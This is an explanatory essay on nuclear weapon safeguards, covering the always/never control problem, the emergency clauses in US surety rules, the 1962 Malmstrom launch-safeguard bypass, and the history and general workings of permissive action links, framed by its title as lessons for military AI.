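# Safeguards that hold in a crisis: nuclear locks, planned crisis modes and military AI

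## Why safeguards are loosened in a crisis

A safeguard on a dangerous weapon is any rule or device meant to stop people from using the weapon by accident or without authority. For example, two officers may have to agree before launching a missile, a bomb may not work until someone enters a code, or a crew may have to check that an order is genuine before acting on it. Nuclear forces have the longest experience with such safeguards. Armed forces that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar choices about which limits to put on a model and who may lift them.

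Safeguards are harder to design against loyal users than against thieves and saboteurs, because nobody inside the force wants a thief or saboteur to succeed. In a crisis, a safeguard often restrains a trained officer with lawful access to the weapon, who expects an attack and believes that the safeguard will get people killed or lose the war. Colleagues share the fear, so they are easy to persuade, and the officer may be right. The Air Force officers who set launch safeguards aside in 1962, while hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service during the Cuban missile crisis, were trying to defend their country. Bruce Blair, who had served in the US Strategic Air Command's airborne command post unit, described a wider pattern in *Mad Fiction*, his review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents. Blair (2014) agreed with Schlosser that the demand for usable weapons had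 overridden concern for their safety, and added that safeguards already inadequate in peacetime "degenerated in a crisis".

### Positive and negative control

Specialists distinguish negative control, the assurance that nobody can use a weapon without proper authority, from positive control, the assurance that the weapon will work whenever the proper authority orders its use. According to *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018), the US president must be able to order a nuclear response reliably after an attack, but no accident, communications failure or unauthorized person must be able to set the forces off. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, because weapons should always launch on a proper order and never without one.

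The two aims conflict because every safeguard adds a condition that a legitimate order must also satisfy. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, measures part of this effect through positive control, the probability that crews receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the measure covers everything from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding, authentication and the operation of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The probabilities multiply, so in Hayes's example, a missile that works 90 percent of the time, with a crew that receives and acts on the order 85 percent of the time, yields a combined figure of 76.5 percent. Suppose a designer adds one more lock, which crews with a proper order open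 in time in 98 cases out of 100. The figure drops to about 75 percent. The new lock may stop nearly every unauthorized use, but it also causes lockouts, the cases where a lock blocks a legitimate and properly ordered use.

The way a state organizes command creates the same conflict as its hardware does. Leaders can let lower commanders fire without further permission, which shortens the response to an attack but means fewer people have to agree before a weapon is fired. Or they can supervise every step of mobilization, which slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to an enemy who strikes the weapons or kills the leaders first. Arceneaux (2023) uses these examples in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* to argue that every nuclear state has to trade reliability against safety and security.

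Spending on communications can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. If communications survive an attack, a genuine order can still arrive quickly, so leaders can leave the locks on for longer. Blair and colleagues put better communications at the top of their list because they help both kinds of control, but few states can afford the systems the United States has. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang 2019) classifies forces by what happens when they lose contact with the leadership. A force that fails safe stays unusable, and one that fails deadly leaves its crews able to fire. A state with weak communications fears that its force will instead "fail impotent", meaning that it can't be used when the state needs it most. Narang expects Pakistan and North Korea, which both keep tight control in peacetime, to shift sharply toward positive control early in a war. Arceneaux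 calls this arrangement conditional control and includes Russia in the same group, since its coded locks would probably come off during mobilization. Such states loosen safeguards in a crisis mainly as a matter of policy, not through poor discipline.

### Written rules, technical locks and crisis modes

The three basic kinds of safeguard are written rules, technical locks and crisis modes. A written rule works only if people, or an AI model, follow it. A technical lock physically or cryptographically prevents an action until someone supplies something the user does not have, such as a code. A crisis mode is a looser configuration that the responsible authority defines and approves before any crisis, including what triggers it and who may invoke it.

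| Design | Who can relax it? | How fast? | Who finds out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The user | At once | Perhaps nobody, unless someone reports or inspects |
| Technical lock | Whoever holds the missing item | As fast as the item can reach the user | The holder, on releasing it |
| Crisis mode | The authority named in the plan, once the trigger occurs | Fast, because the approvals came earlier | Everyone the plan requires the authority to tell |

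A written rule leaves the person under pressure to decide whether to follow it. A lock moves that decision to someone else, who may be calmer but may also be dead or out of contact. Narang notes that specialists have always held that coded locks can delay unauthorized use but cannot rule it out.

A crisis mode needs the other two designs to enforce it. If any officer can declare the trigger met, the mode is no stronger than a written rule. Its advantage is that the people who draft it have time to consider what else should change when a safeguard is relaxed. They can add a compensating control, an extra safeguard that takes effect when another is relaxed, such as requiring a second person to agree or a report to go straight to higher command.

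### The commander's calculation

A small example shows why a reasonable person lets go of a safeguard. All of its numbers are illustrative. Let *p* be the chance, as the commander believes it, of an urgent need that the safeguard would block, and let *L* be the loss from that lockout. Let *q* be the added chance of misuse once the safeguard is off, and *M* the loss from misuse. The commander relaxes the safeguard when

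*p* × *L* > *q* × *M*.

If the losses from misuse and lockout are equal, and removing the lock adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse, the break-even point is a 1 in 10,000 chance of urgent need. On an ordinary day the commander puts that chance at 1 in a million, so the expected loss from misuse is a hundred times the expected loss from lockout, and the lock stays on. In a crisis the estimate rises to 1 in 100. The expected loss from lockout is now a hundred times the expected loss from misuse, and the lock comes off. Only the commander's estimate has changed, and it passed the break-even point long before war became likely.

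The answer depends on how bad each loss would be. If misuse would be a thousand times worse than lockout, break-even moves to 1 in 10, and the commander keeps the lock even in the crisis. Commanders won't always see nuclear weapons this way, because one who thinks that lockout means losing the country's ability to retaliate will rate that loss about as high as any other.

A decision from the 1990s fits the inequality well. A classified Pentagon investigation found that hackers could seize a radio transmitter that the US Navy used to send launch orders to its Trident submarines. As Blair recounts, the Navy rewrote its procedures so that crews would no longer act immediately on an unexpected launch order. Minuteman crews got no such change, because the enemy knows where their silos are and a delay during a surprise attack might mean losing the missiles. A hidden submarine can wait for confirmation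 with little risk of being destroyed.

Nobody has real values to put into the formula. Blair wrote elsewhere that the protection against unauthorized launch "defies precise estimation", because both the control systems and the threats to them are so complex, and that inspections routinely find serious deficiencies. Parts of positive control, by contrast, are graded. Hayes reports that Strategic Command rates the radio links between its airborne launch-control aircraft and the missile silos, counting 99 percent connectivity as satisfactory and anything under 96 percent as unacceptable. A commander who has figures for positive control but none for the protection against unauthorized launch will probably favor positive control.

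The chance of misuse also rises during a crisis. Blair expected the risk of a launch on false warning to spike in a nuclear confrontation, and Narang points out that in some countries troops who have rarely handled nuclear weapons would receive them when stress is greatest. A commander who still uses the peacetime value of *q* in a crisis therefore underestimates the chance of misuse. In the example, though, *q* would have to rise a hundredfold before the commander would put the lock back on.

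### Why sound local choices can add up badly

A commander whose estimates are correct may still choose badly for everyone else, because much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, including neighboring units, allied cities and the population of the country attacked. Suppose the commander counts only harm to people for whom they feel responsible, and that this is a tenth of the total loss from misuse. The break-even point then drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

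The number of units that relax their safeguards also matters. In a crisis involving 1,000 units, each commander might see a 1 in 100 chance of urgent need and relax the safeguard, adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse. If the units fail independently, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5 percent. The benefit doesn't grow in the same way, because if a few dozen ready units could meet the need, relaxing all 1,000 removes at most a 1 percent chance of lockout. Each commander judged urgent need to be 100 times as likely as misuse, and assumed that their own unit would have to act. Across the whole force, misuse is nearly ten times as likely as a lockout that relaxing the safeguards would prevent. Assuming independence is also generous, since a false alarm that reached every unit at once would lead to fewer but much larger incidents.

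Better motives do not prevent this. Philosophers and economists study such cases as Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which people who each act on their own concerns produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another they could have had. The concerns need not be selfish. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* borrows a case from the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf about shipwrecked angels with one biscuit left. Each angel leaves the whole biscuit to the others, so nobody eats and they all starve. The commanders' situation is not exactly the textbook dilemma, since the best choice for one of them may depend on what the rest do. But they too can each act for the common good and together produce a result that none of them wanted.

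When a state raises the readiness of its arsenal early in a crisis, its adversary may read the move as preparation for an attack, as Arceneaux warns. The adversary then raises its own estimate of urgent need and loosens its own safeguards, which the first state takes as proof that it was right. The commander's estimate of urgent need therefore depends partly on the commander's own actions, though the commander treated it as a fact about the world. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, describes a similar link between vulnerable command systems and instability, through the risky steps that states may take to protect their arsenals during a crisis. According to Blair, by the end of the Cold War planners on both sides doubted so strongly that they could retaliate after a first strike that they preferred to launch before it landed. An adversary may instead be deterred. Narang grants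 that releasing weapons to the field early makes Pakistan's threat against an Indian invasion more believable, and a believable threat may prevent the invasion.

### Binding oneself in advance

If judgment in a crisis is predictably bad, one remedy is precommitment, which means deciding beforehand and making the decision hard to reverse. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) examines the traditional view that people precommit while calm to prevent emotional decisions later.

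In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling, who also wrote on nuclear strategy, describes a person who knows what they will choose later and would choose differently if they could decide now. He gives the example of a traveler who would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected. He lists states of mind that are grounds for such measures, including anger, patriotism, revenge, panic and extreme terror, which would be familiar in any command post.

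Andreou distinguishes two ways of holding to an earlier decision. A precommitment device makes departing from the plan impossible or heavily penalizes it. Resoluteness is the willingness to keep to the plan even when one would now prefer something else, and people who have enough of it may not need the device. A technical lock is a precommitment device. A written rule depends on resoluteness, and the calculation above shows how much it takes, since the officer must keep the lock on while believing that the odds favor removing it by a hundred to one.

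A gentler method is compulsory delay. Legislatures require a second reading of a bill, and Schelling observes that such rules stop people from acting on impulses that fade before the wait is over. In a missile attack, the delay would stop rash orders, but it would also stop well-founded orders that are urgent.

The standard objection to precommitment is that the later judgment may be the better one. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a penalty for every cigarette and then learns that he is terminally ill, or that someone has invented harmless tobacco. Emergencies raise the same problem, as when a man who gave up his driving license for good reasons suddenly has to drive. It is unclear whether a commitment designed to be irreversible can include a safe way out. The people who make such commitments are not impartial either. Schelling admits that he writes about getting out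 of bed only when he is awake. Officers who draft safety rules in peacetime are in much the same position, because they are not under attack when they write them.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling suspects that there may be no answer when a person's values alternate, because both selves can be authentic. The question is slightly easier for weapons, because someone else can sometimes check whether a commander's estimate of urgent need rose because of new evidence or because of fear. Binding the commander beforehand is worthwhile only when distortion harms the later judgment more than new information improves it.

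Schelling sketches one way to hold people to an earlier decision while still allowing for a real emergency. Under his imagined contract, a clinic may hold a patient who demands to leave, but if the patient screams, an inspector must come and find out why. If the patient only wants cigarettes, the clinic does not have to let them out. An inspector for a missile crew would have only minutes to investigate, and would have to be someone the same alarm had not already frightened.

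## Written safety rules and how they give way

American nuclear forces rely on written rules, and in the moment the members of a missile crew mostly check each other. No outside inspector can reach them within minutes and judge whether an emergency is real.

The Pentagon's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control is surety. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that governs the subject, sets four standards:

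1. A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
3. Nobody may arm, launch or release one by mistake, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody may gain access or take action without authority, physically or digitally, in a way that could lead to a weapon's loss or unauthorized use.

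The official definition of surety also includes preventing any "degradation of weapon effectiveness", so the same people are responsible for both negative and positive control.

Only the fourth standard has new wording. The old version required "adequate security" and did not mention digital access. A Pentagon official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording takes effect only after the armed services revise their own rules, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) still cites the manual that contains the old wording.

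The standards allow some risk. The 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. For hardware, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) limits the chance that faulty components set off a warhead before launch to one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Engineers can test components against these limits, but nobody can test an officer's obedience that precisely, so for people the Pentagon depends on procedures, supervision and evidence of tampering.

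### Two people and a numbered seal

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts, and the area around them is called a no-lone zone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023) requires both members of a team to have passed a reliability screening, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to spot a wrong or unauthorized step promptly. A guard who doesn't understand the work does not count as the second person. People with access to official information on how someone might bypass a weapon's protections may not serve on a team that could reach one. It is a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper, even if they don't do so.

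The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply the same idea to launch crews. Two officers must be on duty in each underground launch control center. One may sleep, but both must be awake if, for example, the container of authenticators is unlocked or a visitor is present. Both must authenticate an order before starting a launch. Normally, at least two centers in a squadron must also be able to monitor each silo and cancel a launch command. At a Minuteman site described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the final launch command also needed a "vote" from a second center or an airborne command post.

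The protection depends on the two people deciding independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to join an unauthorized act. If they decide separately, the chance that both are willing is 1 in a million. In a crisis, the same alarm may frighten both. If the second officer is then willing half the time when the first is, the joint chance rises to 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as high, even though each officer's own chance is still 1 in 1,000.

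Seals can reveal tampering, but they are too weak to stop anyone. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024), bomber crews use wire and a seal to close the covers over the switches that unlock and prearm the weapons. A missile crew's launch panels carry numbered seals. A two-person team installs these seals and inspects them at each crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed. If a panel's seals are broken or in doubt, two people must keep the panel under continuous control until someone restores the seals, and the unit must investigate. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) barred the people who stored the seals from installing them, which made it harder to break a seal and secretly replace it.

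Reports and inspections are meant to catch whatever the crew misses or hides. Bomber units must investigate and report violations of their safety rules. The services inspect every nuclear unit at least once every 24 months, and a separate Pentagon agency observes some of the inspections. If a unit gets an unsatisfactory rating, its service must tell a senior Pentagon official within 24 hours of the formal critique. Inspecting once every 24 months suits slow decay in training or equipment, but a workaround that lasted two weeks would have only about a 2 percent chance of coinciding with an inspection. Crews check the seals far more often, but they may be checking seals they broke themselves.

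### The emergency clause

According to the U.S. Air Force missile rules, "Safety rules always apply, even during war." The same section allows deviations in an emergency, and a later paragraph lets a commander deviate from a specific rule if the commander reports it as soon as practical. Only two prohibitions allow no deviation: nobody may expend a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, and weapons must stay in American custody until such an order permits their transfer to allied forces. The custody rule hardly matters for missiles in American silos, so the first prohibition is the only one left for a Minuteman crew.

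The official definition of an emergency is an "unexpected occurrence or set of circumstances" in which an accident, natural event, hostile act or combat makes people or equipment unavailable. Their absence "may demand immediate action", which "may require" extraordinary measures to protect, handle, service, secure, transport, jettison or employ nuclear weapons.

Most of this definition depends on the commander's opinion. It uses the word "may" twice and sets no threshold for how likely the need must be. Nobody else has to confirm the emergency, and it has no time limit. The definition also covers measures to employ a weapon, so a commander can declare an emergency because the weapon can't be fired quickly enough. This is the same fear of lockout that appears in the commander's calculation, and the definition gives no break-even point.

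A sincere belief in an emergency may be false. On October 28, 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the North American air defense command heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had put a test tape simulating such an attack into the system. Staff found the mistake only when no explosion followed, according to research by the political scientist Scott Sagan that Connor reports in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. Until then, a commander who heard the warning could honestly have declared an emergency under today's definition.

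The clause has changed since the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), which took its definition from a 1984 Pentagon directive.

| | 1996 missile rules | Current missile rules |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of an emergency | Accident, natural event or combat | Accident, natural event, hostile act or combat |
| Purposes of the emergency measures | To protect, handle, service, transport or employ a weapon | The same, and also to secure or jettison one |
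| What stays forbidden | Firing without an authenticated order | Firing without an authenticated order, or giving up US custody without a valid one |
| Duty to report, in the clause itself | None | As soon as practical |

The current missile rules, which date from 2023 and were last amended by the Air Force in December 2024, use the same definition as the 2024 bomber rules and the 2024 Defense Department instruction. The added duty to report is an improvement, because it gives higher command a chance to learn what happened. The other additions widen the exception. A "hostile act" can come well before combat, while a crisis is still building. The 1996 phrase "set of unexpected circumstances" is also now just "set of circumstances". A lawyer could argue that the earlier "unexpected" in the definition still applies to the circumstances, but a commander could also argue that a shortage everyone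 expected now qualifies.

Some exceptions to the safety rules are limited more strictly than the general clause. A crew may set aside the two-person rule only if a specific safety rule permits it or an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon or critical part, and war plan exercises do not count. If a plan to disperse bombers to other airfields would conflict with the safety rules, the Secretary of Defense has to approve the plan before anyone carries it out, a step the general clause does not require.

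There is still a good case for the clause. Changing the rules takes a formal study and approvals from several offices, and no drafter can foresee every fire or collapsed door. A technician who has to leave a colleague alone with a warhead to get help for an injured third person should not have to wait for permission. The problem is that the definition treats this case and the fear of being unable to fire the weapon as the same kind of event.

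The remaining prohibition is also a written rule. Suppose a commander declares an emergency, lets an officer work alone, ignores a broken seal and bypasses the required vote from a second center. The commander could argue that the clause allows each step as long as a report follows. After that, unless the weapon also has a coded lock, only the crew's willingness to wait for an authenticated order prevents a launch.

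### Malmstrom, October 1962

The best-known allegation that officers bypassed launch safeguards concerns Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the Air Force was installing its first Minuteman missiles when the Cuban crisis began. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, crews started installing the first missile early on October 21, 1962, and it went on alert five days later. The University of Arkansas Press's *Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) records that the first flight, or group, of missiles followed on October 27, in a posture that "more closely approached emergency combat status than true alert".

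The Air Force already knew that launch control needed improvement. The *Fletcher Committee Report* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) lists an August 1961 study on increasing the Minuteman's protection against inadvertent launch.

Sagan found evidence that officers at Malmstrom had "jerry-rigged" the missiles to give themselves "the independent ability to launch missiles immediately". According to Connor, this bypassed the normal safety rules and would have let the officers launch without authorization from Washington. Connor does not say which parts they altered. The word "independent" suggests that they removed the need for agreement from outside their own control center. A Minuteman flight has one center for ten missiles, so with a single flight on alert there was probably no second center ready to give that agreement. If the officers had followed the normal rules, the country's newest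 missiles might have been unable to fire promptly during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The officers gave themselves this ability presumably so that they could carry out a proper order quickly, and nothing in this account suggests that anyone tried to start a war. But a crew acting on a false alarm could have used the same ability, as could one officer who persuaded the others.

An investigation followed the crisis, but Sagan told a conference that somebody had altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done. If so, the investigators examined a safer system than the one that existed in October, and their superiors had no reason to fix the problem.

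Some parts of this story are better supported than others. The Air Force's own chronology records the rush to put missiles on alert and their irregular posture. The evidence for the bypass and the cover-up comes from Sagan's research, which Connor reported shortly before Sagan published *The Limits of Safety* in 1993. The entry about "emergency combat status" fits Sagan's account, but it would also fit shortcuts that headquarters had approved. Tidy investigation papers would neither refute nor confirm his account, since he says that someone tampered with them. The bypass probably happened, given how closely the known circumstances match it, but it is much less certain which equipment the officers changed and who knew at the time.

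Under current rules, a lone control center must have four crew members inside instead of two when the operational launch panels are present. The officers in 1962 seem to have improvised their solution.

### From exception to habit

Rules tend to give way first through reinterpretation, when someone decides that the present case is not the kind the rule was meant for. The emergency definition makes this easy. Minor rules leave similar room for interpretation. The Air Force's supplement for Europe treats a seal as accidentally broken if it breaks during handling or a two-person team sees how it happened, and an accidental break during authorized work needs no mishap report. This spares units a good deal of pointless paperwork, but it also makes the classification depend on what the people who were there report.

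Even after people reinterpret a written rule, the equipment may still block what they want to do. The next step is a local workaround, usually made by people with the skill and access to change how the system behaves. At Malmstrom, they apparently solved a real problem this way within days. A missile that needs one launch vote looks the same from the outside as one that needs two.

People then hide the workaround because it is hard to explain once the danger has passed. Under the 2013 rules, service members who broke the two-person requirements had violated military law. The threat of punishment discourages violations, but also the reports that the emergency clause now requires. A hidden deviation does more harm than an open one because headquarters keeps planning as if the safeguard were in place. In Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Michael Krepon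 writes that the leading deterrence theorists dealt mostly with rational, unitary actors, while Sagan and Blair focused on accidents and bureaucratic error. If Sagan is right about Malmstrom, the unit and its superiors had opposing interests in what the investigation found.

A workaround that causes no accident can become normal practice, because newcomers learn it as the way the job is done. The Malmstrom case provides no evidence of this, but a 2007 incident comes closer. A B-52 crew mistakenly carried nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody guarded the plane for about nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Air Force Safety Plan Focuses on Nukes, Space, and ACE*. There was no crisis or urgent need, and such a flight is hard to explain unless people had grown used to skipping checks or doing them carelessly. The Air Force responded with new training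 procedures and standards, and created a command to oversee nuclear surety.

Looser wording does not always make a safety rule worse. In 2013 the stated purpose of the two-person rule was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong or unauthorized act. The current purpose is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is a weaker guarantee but a more accurate description of what two people in a room can do.

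### What rules do well

A written rule that requires a second person and a piece of numbered wire costs far less than redesigning a missile. An organization can also change a rule without changing the hardware, as the Navy did when it rewrote its submarine launch procedures.

Rules can also allow for circumstances that a lock would handle badly. In a no-lone zone, a person may step out of sight into a lavatory if it gives no access to the weapon and the rest of the team knows where they are. A sensor that counted people would probably raise an alarm, whereas a person applying the rule can see why it exists and whether that reason holds.

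But people may follow a rule or plan without using that judgment. During the missile crisis, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of ten missiles set aside for tests at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Arms Control Wonk quotes Sagan's account of how the tenth was launched over the Pacific on a test flight at 4 a.m. on October 26, as scheduled, without further orders from political leaders in Washington. According to Sagan, no one in the responsible organizations considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the nine warheads and mistake the tenth missile for an attack.

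Some crews have kept to a rule under pressure at least as severe as Malmstrom's. During the same crisis, US Navy ships were using depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Krepon recounts that three officers voted on whether to fire its nuclear torpedo, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed it. The rule requiring the officers' consent prevented the launch only because Arkhipov refused. If all three had been equally frightened, they could have fired the torpedo without breaking the rule.

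Written safety rules faced a milder test in 2010, when a control center in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes. Air Force officials quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) said the crews isolated the fault and returned the system to normal. Nobody expected an attack that day, so the crews had little temptation to improvise.

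A more dramatic story from Okinawa, Japan, deserves less weight. The veteran John Bordne has said that missile crews there received what looked like launch orders during the Cuban missile crisis and held back. Behind the Black's *The Okinawa missiles of October* calls the story unconfirmed. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), who served on a Mace missile team in Germany, demanded hard evidence for it.

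These cases disprove the claim that rules always erode under pressure. They can't show how often rules erode, because crews that follow the rules rarely enter the historical record and crews that break them may hide it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that no unintended nuclear explosion has occurred, despite a long list of accidents and errors. If the annual risk had been constant, about 80 years without such an explosion would rule out only a risk above roughly 3.7 percent per year, at 95 percent confidence.

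A safety rule is likely to hold better when breaking it requires the active help of someone who might refuse. On the submarine B-59, the others needed Arkhipov's agreement, and he was in the room to refuse it. At Malmstrom, the officers needed agreement from elsewhere, but they apparently found a technical way to do without it.

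## How electronic locks on nuclear weapons work

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents the people beside a nuclear weapon from arming it until someone elsewhere gives them a numeric code. A local workaround like the one at Malmstrom would not give them that code.

The United States developed PALs mainly because of worries about its weapons in Europe. In late 1960 a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases there, with the Los Alamos weapons physicist Harold Agnew as its scientific adviser. According to an often repeated story, the visitors saw German or Turkish aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked how he would stop an unauthorized takeoff, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot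 the bomb instead.

President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further transfers of weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including weapons for American forces.

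Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Keep a weapon unusable after an organized group or a foreign power has seized it.

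Wiesner thought existing safeguards went some way toward the first aim. On the third, which is the crisis problem, he was confident that the available equipment would "certainly deter" troops from unauthorized use. The fourth could not be achieved until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Of the five programs he offered, the narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the widest, at $23.4 million, with completion expected in August 1964.

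### From the code to the arming circuit

The lock began as a safety device. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical systems of American nuclear weapons, were fitting warheads with sensors that recognized the motion of flight. A demolition charge never flies, so a sensor has nothing distinctive to detect. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts that the engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside the weapon. Agnew had heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960, and after his trip to Europe he realized that it could keep a weapon locked until someone sent the right signal.

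Sandia called the device a "Prescribed Action Link", but the armed services insisted on "Permissive", which suggests that the device lets them do something. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link", which would better explain their objection.

American weapons designers described the basic arrangement in a proposal of January 1961. An operator enters a number at an accessible point on the weapon, and a cable carries the signal to a decoder in a part that is hard to reach. Only if the number matches the one in the decoder does a switch close and complete a circuit that the weapon needs for arming. A correct code only puts the weapon in the state it would have been in without a lock, so the crew still needs a lawful order and must complete all the other arming steps.

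The later designs are classified, and much of what people write about them is inference. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, considers several possibilities, including a lock that interrupts the high-voltage supply and one that uses the code to decrypt timing information or software inside the weapon. He found hints of the first in several sources but no published evidence for encrypted timing. He concludes that he still doesn't "know anything definite on how PALs work".

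If the decoder only gives a yes or a no, the lock's security depends entirely on keeping people away from the circuit behind it. It depends less on this if the code is a decryption key, because the weapon then lacks something it needs until the code arrives. Public sources don't establish whether any American weapon uses its code as a decryption key. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA) has said that NSAM 160 led the agency to invent public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind digital signatures. Bellovin found no sign of it in the locks, whose codes are too short for any known public-key system.

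### Six kinds of lock

| Lock | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | A physical block on a socket, circuit or control; later versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews opened with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Entry from an aircraft cockpit; code checking, relocking and rekeying (changing the code) |
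| Category C | 6 digits | A limit on wrong attempts |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several valid codes, including codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | A much longer code |

Group codes let headquarters unlock one set of weapons with a single transmission and leave the others locked. A training code produces a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything.

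The sources are less consistent than the table suggests. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), a declassified report to the president by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, describes Categories A and B as having one code out of 10,000 and no limit on attempts. According to other accounts, later Category B locks did have a limit. The official report is the better authority, although it covers both categories in one sentence and could have omitted a late variant. Its released text never mentions Category C, which may be another name for that variant. Some sources also give Category A a five-digit code.

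The mechanical locks were a stopgap for bombs that could not easily take the electrical device. Wiesner proposed fitting a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, the part that completes the weapon's circuits. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. He had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a small missile that might be deployed far forward, where capture was presumably most likely.

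The U.S. Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs "supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons. The two-person rule and the authentication of orders stayed in force alongside the locks. (The catalog date is probably a little early, because the document mentions the Department of Energy, which was founded in 1977.)

### Guessing the code

Suppose a thief doesn't know an *n*-digit code, all codes are equally likely, and the weapon allows *k* different guesses before it shuts down. The chance of success is

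*k* / 10^*n*.

The real limits on guesses are not public, so every value of *k* here is illustrative. With ten guesses, the thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code, 1 in 100,000 for six digits and 1 in 100 billion for twelve. With no limit, the thief would eventually find the code. At ten seconds per attempt, a person could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours.

Extra codes make guessing easier. If *m* codes unlock the weapon, the chance that *k* guesses at an *n*-digit code will succeed is roughly *m* × *k* / 10^*n*. Category D locks reportedly accept six unlock codes, so ten guesses would succeed about once in 17,000 thefts instead of once in 100,000. Being able to unlock weapons in groups is probably worth the added risk.

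A limit on attempts can also lock out a legitimate crew, because the lock can't distinguish a tired crew's typing errors from a thief's guesses. Suppose a crew gets each digit wrong 1 percent of the time, independently. A six-digit entry then fails about 6 percent of the time, and a lock that allows three tries shuts out the crew about once in 5,000 uses. A twelve-digit entry fails more often, about 11 percent of the time, but the longer code allows a higher limit. With ten tries, the crew is shut out about once in 3 billion uses, and a thief's chance of guessing the code is still 300,000 times lower than with three tries at six digits.

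So a longer code can improve both negative and positive control, which few safeguards do. The calculation leaves out cases where headquarters sends the wrong code or the message arrives garbled. In those cases, every attempt fails, and a crew that keeps trying may disable its own weapon.

### Picking and bypassing

Someone can pick a lock by finding the right code, or bypass it by reaching whatever it protects without the code. Adding digits to the code makes the lock harder to pick but no harder to bypass.

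Sandia learned early that a lock could survive one attack and still be insecure. Specialists at an NSA facility spent about two weeks trying to pick the first PAL switch and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, then found a way to do it. Sandia later set up teams, which it called blackhats, to try to defeat its own locks, and hired two outside firms to do the same. Stevens explains that the engineers needed this testing because they had no specification of which threats the locks should withstand.

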